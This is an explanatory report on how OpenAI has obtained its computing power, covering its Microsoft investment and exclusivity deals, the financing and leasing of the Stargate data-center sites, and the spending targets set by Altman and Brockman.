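# Who has led OpenAI's compute and data-center scaling, from the Microsoft deals to Stargate

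## How Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs its models on some of the world's largest clusters of specialised chips. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has set the ambition for expanding this computing power, and Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, has been the senior executive for infrastructure. Peter Hoeschele and others first held the job below Brockman, followed by Sachin Katti. In October 2026 the job went to Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at Elon Musk's company xAI (Constantin, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, 2026).

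For most of OpenAI's history, Microsoft owned the machines OpenAI used, and Microsoft's money and contract terms determined much of what Altman and Brockman could do.

### Compute and gigawatts

Compute is the processing capacity, from chips and the systems around them, that a company uses to train and run AI models. During training, the chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model for users, so every question someone types into ChatGPT uses a little compute. Inference continues after a training run ends, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and how much they ask. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and engineers link thousands of them to work as one machine.

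The industry measures its biggest data centers in gigawatts. One gigawatt is one billion watts of electrical power, roughly what 750,000 American homes need, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, a Fortune profile of Brockman (Goldman, 2025). Newer chips do more computation per watt, so two one-gigawatt sites of different ages can differ a good deal in compute. Companies quote gigawatts as readily for sites they have only announced as for those already running.

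### Looking for a supplier, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit and rented its first computing power from Amazon's cloud business, paying $10 million for $50 million of computing. Those figures come from an internal Microsoft slide deck, one of more than 200 documents that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers for Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, picked the documents to support his case, so the record is partial, but it is still the best view of how OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with each other. In August 2016 Altman told Musk by email that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of compute from Microsoft over three years. That November OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, its primary platform.

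Within months, $50 million looked small. Brockman told Goldman that the company began projecting its hardware needs in 2017 and thought "maybe we'll need $10 billion worth of hardware". "At that point, you need data centers," he said. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline that dates this realisation to early 2017 and puts the need at "billions of dollars". In a separate account of its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI spoke of billions of dollars per year. The accounts agree on the date and rough size, but all are recollections. Brockman was speaking eight years later, and OpenAI wrote the other two while defending its decision to set up a for-profit arm, which it justified by the need for billions.

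A nonprofit living on donations could not raise that kind of money, so its leaders considered other options, including buying a chip company. In emails from the lawsuit, reported by Data Center Dynamics, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed buying the chip designer Cerebras, probably through Musk's carmaker Tesla. It is unclear how far those talks went.

OpenAI also asked Microsoft for much more computing power. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI wanted them to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Altman followed up with a formal pitch in August. GeekWire found in the filings that Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, had told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By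 early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

### The 2019 bargain

Microsoft changed its mind about OpenAI mostly because of Google. In June 2019, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between the two companies in training models. That month he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. In their memo, later an exhibit at the trial that GeekWire covered in May 2026, they based their case on infrastructure as much as research. Google had pulled ahead with its own training systems, and Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Azure lacked what Scott called a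 "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that serving it would show Microsoft what it needed to build. Two years earlier, Microsoft had turned OpenAI away because of the size of its demands.

Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. It is therefore fairly clear who made the 2019 decision at Microsoft. On OpenAI's side, the filings mostly show Altman dealing with Microsoft. Brockman appears in them on a call with Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, and he signed OpenAI's announcement of the deal, but it is uncertain how much of the negotiating he did.

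Microsoft and OpenAI announced their agreement on July 22, 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and had an option to invest a second billion. In return, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, build new supercomputing systems there with Microsoft, and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the resulting technology (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft would also become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman explained in OpenAI's announcement that its research needed "a lot of capital for computational power". The obvious way to pay for it was to build a product, but that would have changed the company's focus, so OpenAI intended to license its technology to Microsoft instead.

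Microsoft also effectively gained a veto over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of corporate structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the documents GeekWire reviewed, describes the approval rights. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by the capital each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. OpenAI also had to rent its computing from Microsoft. Hood wrote to Nadella at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would gain more from Azure revenue than from the capped return on its investment.

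Scott testified that the first supercomputer was ready within six months. Microsoft revealed it in May 2020, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it had 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. According to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, a compilation of the company's public disclosures, the GPUs were Nvidia V100s and the machine trained GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Microsoft estimated that the system would rank fifth in the world but never submitted a benchmark score. Altman said OpenAI asked itself, "If we could design our dream system, what would it look like?" and Microsoft then built it.

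In March 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI closed a further round of up to $2 billion, which they did not disclose until January 2023. During the negotiations Altman had told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, noted in 2022 that the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue. According to her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that much revenue before investing as much as $10 billion more.

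On January 23, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without naming a sum. According to figures from the trial reported by Quartz (2026), the rounds were $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a Microsoft filing with the same total, $13 billion in funding commitments, of which the company had paid $11.6 billion by September 30, 2025. The 2023 agreement kept the exclusivity and specified that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work across research, products and the API, which lets other developers build on its models. OpenAI (2023) said at the time that it trained all of its models on Azure supercomputers.

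### What exclusivity cost each side

Because OpenAI could not use other cloud companies, it could grow only as fast as Microsoft could build. About two months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Altman texted Nadella that the service had hit its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The contract was probably not the main cause of the shortage, since ChatGPT grew faster than any consumer application before it and a rival cloud company might have had no chips to spare either. But later terms show that OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to build its own capacity.

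Nadella testified in May 2026 that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door", GeekWire reported from the courtroom. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, he said, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing resources. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he said. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft would end up in the position of IBM, which had brought in the young Microsoft as a partner on its personal computer. He relied on rights to OpenAI's technology to protect Microsoft against that.

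Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of the fiscal year in June 2026, including Azure infrastructure and hosting costs. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is at most about 13 percent of that total, so most of the spending was on building and running data centers.

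### How the exclusivity loosened

In March 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data-center project that could cost as much as $100 billion and include a supercomputer called Stargate, which might start up in 2028. The planned computing power exceeded anything in the companies' original deal, and Microsoft was the likely funder. The companies never announced such a project, and the name Stargate later went to a different one, a venture that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced on January 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists Microsoft as a technology partner but not as a funder.

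Microsoft changed its contract with OpenAI the same day, replacing its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to go to Microsoft first when it wanted more compute, but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft (2025) said it had also approved OpenAI's building of additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, though neither company gave its size. The API, which accounted for much of the cloud revenue, stayed exclusive to Azure.

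Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, when OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025. The restructuring turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft, whose approval rights covered the change, held a stake of roughly 27 percent afterward, worth about $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave no deadline for the spending. The API remained exclusive to Azure until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An expert panel would have to verify any claim that AGI had been reached.

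Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which it had held only briefly, in exchange for a guaranteed order. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) attributes the decision to the size of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had by then committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion a year, much more than Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet. This is a reporter's interpretation, but it fits what Nadella later said about having to choose between two supercomputers. The right would have been worth little to Microsoft if it expected to turn down most of OpenAI's orders.

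Microsoft's remaining exclusivity ended on April 27, 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft is still its "primary cloud partner", and new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products in exchange for the lost exclusivity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Amazon soon moved to offer the models on its own cloud.

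It is less clear who pushed for these changes than who made the 2019 deal. Microsoft announced all three sets of terms without saying who had negotiated them. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected an OpenAI request for approval, which suggests that it did not use its veto to block the move to other suppliers. But it is not known whether Altman or Brockman demanded the freedom to build elsewhere, or whether Nadella decided first that Microsoft had paid for enough computing power.

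Microsoft is still a major supplier to OpenAI after losing exclusivity. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of the total. Wetter had put Microsoft's direct revenue from the whole partnership, up to March 2025, at about $9.5 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of revenue, but OpenAI is plainly buying far more from Microsoft than before, even though it can now buy elsewhere.

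## The Stargate venture and who pays for, builds and runs its data centers

President Donald Trump announced the Stargate venture at the White House on January 21, 2025, the same day Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity. Altman joined Trump, along with Larry Ellison of the cloud and database company Oracle and Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the first equity funders. OpenAI said that SoftBank had "financial responsibility", that OpenAI had "operational responsibility", and that Son would be chairman.

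The plan was for Son to raise the money and OpenAI to run the data centers, but very little of the computing capacity OpenAI uses today came from that arrangement.

### The money behind the announcement

Two days later The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion for a 40 percent stake in the venture, and that Oracle and MGX would put in $7 billion each. Those contributions would cover about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full $500 billion. Outside investors and lenders would supply the rest. OpenAI had never made a profit, so it would also have to raise its share from investors.

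Elon Musk said almost at once that the venture lacked the promised financing, and Altman denied it. Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, called the backing "quite solid". None of them was neutral. Musk ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, and SoftBank owns most of Arm. But Musk's objection held up fairly well. In August 2025 Bloomberg News reported that the venture had not started and had raised no funds toward its $500 billion budget. Bloomberg attributed this to market uncertainty, American trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware.

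Yet thousands of people were already building a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Other companies were paying for it.

### Abilene, layer by layer

Work at Abilene began in June 2024, seven months before the White House announcement. The developer, the infrastructure company Crusoe, formed a $3.4 billion joint venture in October 2024 with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture was to fund two buildings with 206 megawatts of capacity, which Crusoe would design, build and manage, according to its law firm, Paul Hastings (2024). In May 2025 the three partners expanded the plan to eight buildings, 1.2 gigawatts and $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). JPMorgan Chase provided most of the debt, in two loans that Notebookcheck put at $9.6 billion.

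Oracle agreed to lease the whole site for 15 years and to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips, whose computing power it would lease to OpenAI. Those terms come from the Financial Times, as summarised in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. Oracle's cloud software runs the machines.

OpenAI comes at the end of this chain. It does not own the buildings or the chips, and it does not rent directly from the landlord. The commentator M.G. Siegler pointed out in 2025 that the Stargate venture was not in the chain either, although several of its partners were. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying Oracle mainly with SoftBank's money, which would make SoftBank only an indirect funder of Abilene.

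OpenAI had considered doing more of this itself. According to 3DTested, which relays reporting by The Information, its staff travelled the country looking for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Its leaders discussed making Stargate an independent company that would build data centers and rent them back to OpenAI. They dropped the idea when they found that OpenAI would pay a heavy premium to borrow, while lenders offered much better terms if a company like Oracle signed the lease. 3DTested is a weak source, but its account fits the contracts at Abilene.

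OpenAI controls its own demand, so it could turn down a large expansion at Abilene, but it could not keep the land from going to another company. The developers had hoped to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI declined the extra capacity in March 2026, and Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, said the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Crusoe then agreed to build two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next door for Microsoft.

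### Contracted and running

OpenAI announced far more capacity than had been built. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) put the total, including Abilene, at more than 5 gigawatts "under development". On September 23 OpenAI announced five more sites, in Shackelford County and Milam County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Lordstown, Ohio; and an undisclosed Midwestern location. These brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. OpenAI expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

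By April 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found active development at seven American sites. The table draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which identified the chips' planned owners from 2025 announcements.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
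| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |

OpenAI owns the chips at none of them, and only Abilene was running.

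On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "already surpassed" its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described the milestone as signed contracts for 10 gigawatts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* traced 2 of the latest 3 gigawatts to Amazon. A week earlier, Oracle had posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which is 2 percent of 10 gigawatts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not list the contracts it was counting, and the total may include some of the other companies' clouds it uses. Still, nearly all of the Stargate capacity was contracted but not yet operating.

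The goal also shifted a little. OpenAI now says it committed to 10 gigawatts when it announced Stargate, but the announcement gave only a sum of money.

Abilene has grown quickly since April. On September 10 Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight were running by November 1, with 824 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers. (The site's 1.2 gigawatts includes cooling and other uses.) That the last two buildings were running is a guess based on satellite pictures and earlier construction times, and Epoch AI has guessed too early before. In mid-April it thought four buildings were working, then revised the number to two after Oracle's post. But the site is certainly working, since OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

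The other sites are well behind. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* recorded no power online in Milam County. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

OpenAI has pulled back from some plans abroad. It had promised a British project, starting at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, with perhaps 8,000 Nvidia GPUs in early 2026 and up to 31,000 later. It paused the project in April 2026, citing "restrictive regulations" and "high energy costs". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed. Narayan had a government's reputation to defend, but British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI made its promise, so energy costs alone don't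 convincingly explain the pause.

In Narvik, Norway, OpenAI gave up its plan to take capacity directly from the developer, the British company Nscale. Microsoft took over the lease, and OpenAI would rent computing power there from Microsoft. OpenAI dropped the lease and the long obligation to the landlord that came with it, so The Decoder is not quite accurate in counting Norway as a site that OpenAI dropped entirely.

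### How the name came loose from the company

Stargate was first the name of a supercomputer that OpenAI and Microsoft had planned. In January 2025 it became the name of a company with four shareholders and a chairman. By May 2025 it was also the name of a project in the United Arab Emirates, which was outside the venture's American remit and had a local company, G42, among its partners. OpenAI was calling Stargate its "AI infrastructure platform" in July, and its "long-term effort" to build compute by April 2026. OpenAI described it to the Financial Times as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", and Bloomberg called it a "catchall brand".

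Son chairs the Stargate venture, but that does not put him in charge of the Stargate program, which includes Oracle's data centers and whatever else OpenAI chooses to include. Similarly, OpenAI's count of 10 gigawatts does not show that the venture raised its $500 billion. Even Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that advised on Abilene's financing, mistakenly called Stargate a "federal government initiative" in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), although all four of its announced equity funders were companies.

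The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large separate deals with Oracle and others. For months, the partners had argued over who would have ultimate control of the data centers. They agreed that at one Texas site, apparently Milam County, SoftBank would own and develop the data center and OpenAI would design and operate it under a long lease. This is quite close to the January 2025 division of responsibilities, but it covers only one site.

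### Building or renting

In March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had scrapped its plans to build and own data centers and would rent capacity from cloud companies instead. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* called this a significant retreat. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) linked the change to a reorganization under Katti the same month. In April, in what reads like a reply, OpenAI said, "Our strategy has not changed because the reality has not changed".

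The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI defined its strategy as getting more compute and added that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve", so renting data centers was consistent with that strategy. The Information was reporting on ownership, and OpenAI had plainly given up its plan to own data centers, which its cost of borrowing had made unattractive from the start. This changed OpenAI's intentions more than its practice, since it was already renting at Abilene, its flagship and the only American Stargate site then running.

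Renting leaves OpenAI dependent on landlords and cloud companies to finish on time, and they depend on OpenAI to keep paying. One person who spoke to the Financial Times preferred Microsoft as a tenant because "they are more creditworthy". Another, familiar with Microsoft's decision to take over in Norway, said some partners felt "let down and misled".

Two projects from the summer of 2026 show how OpenAI now divides the work. It is leading the design of the one in Georgia, and the one in Ohio is a lease larger than any the industry had tried before.

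#### Georgia

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it is "designing and developing" a site near Savannah called Project Camellia (*Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*). The utility Georgia Power is to supply 3.2 gigawatts in stages between 2028 and 2032. The Effingham Herald reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told local people this was the first site where the company was "going in at the ground level and building it, designing it".

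Katti explained that after two or three generations of data centers, OpenAI thought it knew how to build them more cheaply and quickly, and wanted to lead the whole design. It also planned to develop a standard design and gradually publish it for others to use, much as Meta did with its Open Compute Project in 2011. Katti's remarks appear in 金融界's Chinese financial news report *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026).

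The site is usually said to cost $30 billion, and *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) attributes all of that spending to OpenAI in its headline. Katti was more careful, saying that OpenAI had pledged $20 billion of investment to the county in return for incentives, and that the total would pass $30 billion if the site reached its full size. OpenAI was looking for partners to help finance and build the project, and might operate part of it itself. Its announcement left the financing and operating model open. The $30 billion probably excludes most of the cost of the chips. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports Nvidia's estimate that AI infrastructure costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt in full. At that rate, 3.2 gigawatts would cost at least $160 billion.

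The Georgia project is good evidence that OpenAI has taken over design, which it had left to developers like Crusoe at Abilene, but it doesn't yet show that OpenAI will own a data center. The project may not be part of Stargate. Spiess, writing for a property news site, places it outside the $500 billion program.

#### Ohio

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus called PORTS-Pike, at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data-center developer, will build, own and operate it. OpenAI (2026) says it will begin paying only as SB Energy completes each part. OpenAI and SoftBank were already investors in SB Energy, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI announced that partnership, Brockman said it would combine SB Energy's development skills with OpenAI's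 "deep domain expertise in data center engineering".

Reports give the size of the campus as either 8 or 10 gigawatts, depending on whether they count IT power or power generation. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation to support 8 gigawatts of IT power, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), Nvidia's lawyers on the deal. A gap like this is normally due to cooling and electrical losses. OpenAI is leasing the 8 gigawatts of IT power. The power plant alone should cost $33 billion and the transmission lines another $4.2 billion, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

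SB Energy has to borrow heavily to build all this, and its lenders must worry about whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. Nvidia has agreed to take on up to $105 billion of that risk. If OpenAI abandoned the lease, SB Energy would look for another tenant. If it found none and had to sell the site for less than an agreed value, Nvidia would make up the difference. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this to the guarantee behind a car lease. The headline slightly overstates this, since Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the support also covers "defined portions of lease and power payments".

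The guarantee applies only to the land, power supply and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to extend the arrangement to the other 3.75 gigawatts (NVIDIA (2026)). The guarantee takes effect in stages from 2028 to 2030 and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, DataCenterNews reported. OpenAI has also agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but if it could not afford its rent, it might struggle to repay Nvidia too.

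In return, only Nvidia's chips may go into the campus. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Critics call this circular financing, in which a chip maker helps fund the demand for its own chips. When reports in July suggested a guarantee of as much as $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day, according to Hong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answers that the company is securing long-lived sites that OpenAI can refit with each new generation of chips. The lower cap reduces what Nvidia could lose, but the concern remains because the rent still depends on OpenAI's future revenue and on what investors will give it.

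In June, while the lease was still being negotiated, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described it as finalizing OpenAI's shift from building data centers to renting them. That seems right for ownership and operation, since SB Energy will own and run the site. Nvidia's credit makes the site easier to finance. OpenAI will still have some say in the engineering, because it is working with Nvidia on design, testing and commissioning.

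OpenAI expects the campus's first 800 megawatts in 2028, supplied largely over existing lines owned by the utility AEP. The rest, which is most of the campus, needs new gas plants, transmission lines, permits and financing, and construction should last until 2032.

Local opposition could slow it further. Lordstown has already banned future data centers, and in November 2026 American voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, and to publish a compact for each site. According to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI also pledged financial assurances to protect other electricity customers if a project falls through.

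## How Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set the targets and made the deals

Altman sets the targets that lead to sites like those in Ohio and Georgia, often before anyone has arranged the money. Brockman works with the suppliers who could meet those targets. Peter Hoeschele, who ran the Stargate team under Brockman, told Goldman that at OpenAI's best "Sam is laying out our vision, and Greg is making it a reality". Hoeschele was praising his own bosses, but his description fits most of what the two men have said and signed since 2024.

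### Altman's figures

The largest figure linked to Altman comes from a February 2024 Wall Street Journal report that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's chip-making capacity at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman the next month that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. The reported plan covered chip factories and power for the whole industry, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI itself wanted.

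On September 23, 2025, the day OpenAI announced five more Stargate sites, Altman wrote on his blog that he wanted a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expected this to take years and set no date. That rate would be 52 gigawatts a year, about five times OpenAI's entire Stargate goal.

A month later, Altman said OpenAI's existing agreements with its partners totaled about 30 gigawatts, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. He repeated the dollar figure on November 6 and said the commitments ran over eight years.

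OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments for 30 gigawatts works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt. That price is believable, since Stargate's $500 billion for 10 gigawatts is $50 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia estimates the full cost at $50 billion to $60 billion. The total is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's revenue, which Goldman put at about $13 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the commitments. A full year of 2025 revenue would have bought a little over a quarter of a gigawatt. Spread evenly over eight years, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, though OpenAI would pay less at first and more later.

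At $47 billion per gigawatt, building a gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year. Altman reportedly hoped to add $1 trillion of infrastructure a year, which would pay for that pace only if the cost fell to about $19 billion per gigawatt, though he said that building a gigawatt a week depended on much lower costs.

The figures from 2026 look smaller. OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, which relays CNBC's reporting. By late August the company had raised its forecast to about $750 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职 高管接连出走引发关注* (2026). Some reports give $665 billion instead, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the same costs.

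| Date | Figure | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (press report) | $5–7 trillion | Chip factories and power for the whole industry | None given |
| January 2025 | $500 billion, which OpenAI later equated with 10 GW | The Stargate venture's planned American investment | Four years |
| September 2025 | 1 GW a week | A building rate that Altman hoped to reach | No date |
| October and November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW | OpenAI's commitments with its partners | Eight years |
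| 2026, before the August increase | About $600 billion | OpenAI's spending on compute | To 2030 |
| August 2026 | About $750 billion | OpenAI's spending on compute | To 2030 |

Only the $600 billion and $750 billion figures are directly comparable, and between them planned spending rose by a quarter. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may partly be a retreat, but the two figures also cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion in commitments runs for eight years, to about 2033, while the spending plans stop at 2030. If the $750 billion covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year, not far below the $175 billion a year for the $1.4 trillion.

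In his most recent remarks, at a conference in Menlo Park, California, on November 16, 2026, Altman said that the number of chip makers had grown and that many of them were counting on OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other buyers to take most of their output, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He said OpenAI had only a "limited amount of demand and data centers". Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reads this as a worry about timing, since Altman still expected demand for compute to grow over the long term. Altman also called the data-center buildout itself solid, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Heroes have flaws’*.

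This was a change of emphasis for Altman, who had spent years warning of shortages. Large buyers also benefit from reminding sellers that they have competition. Altman was still worried about some kinds of chips. *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) reported that two weeks earlier he had called it "terrible" that people own computers full of scarce memory chips they barely use.

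Altman was also less optimistic than usual about construction. He said data centers would get built, but that the current way of building them and dealing with communities "is not working for people", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026). He sympathised with people who did not want one nearby and pointed out that America has plenty of space.

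### Why spend so far ahead of revenue?

Altman justifies the spending with a loop that OpenAI called its "flywheel" in April 2026. More compute allows better models, better models attract more use, and more use brings in revenue that OpenAI can spend on more compute. If this is right, today's revenue is a poor measure of what the company can afford, because the shortage of compute is holding revenue down.

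Brockman made nearly the same claim to Goldman. He said that with ten times the compute, OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue, but he didn't think it would be far off.

OpenAI's history gives this some support. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Over the same period, its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, so each gigawatt corresponded to roughly $10 billion of revenue a year throughout. But this pattern does not show that buying compute creates demand, because compute and revenue would also have risen together if ChatGPT's popularity had come first and OpenAI had bought machines to keep up.

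Even if the ratio holds, the margin is thin. A gigawatt that costs $47 billion and lasts five years costs more than $9 billion a year, which is almost all of the $10 billion it brings in annually, before OpenAI pays its staff. The buildings last longer than five years, but the chips may not. At 30 gigawatts, the same ratio would give revenue of about $300 billion a year, some 23 times what OpenAI earned in 2025. For the loop to pay for itself, each gigawatt has to cost less or earn more.

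Bigger training runs must also keep producing better models. Brockman is confident that they will, and told Goldman "There's no bend in the scaling laws", the regular improvement that researchers see when they train larger models on more data and chips. Customers must choose OpenAI's models over a rival's and keep paying as their use grows. In June 2026 Altman admitted that the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, was becoming "a huge issue" for customers (Morales (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*). If they respond by demanding lower prices, use can grow much faster than revenue.

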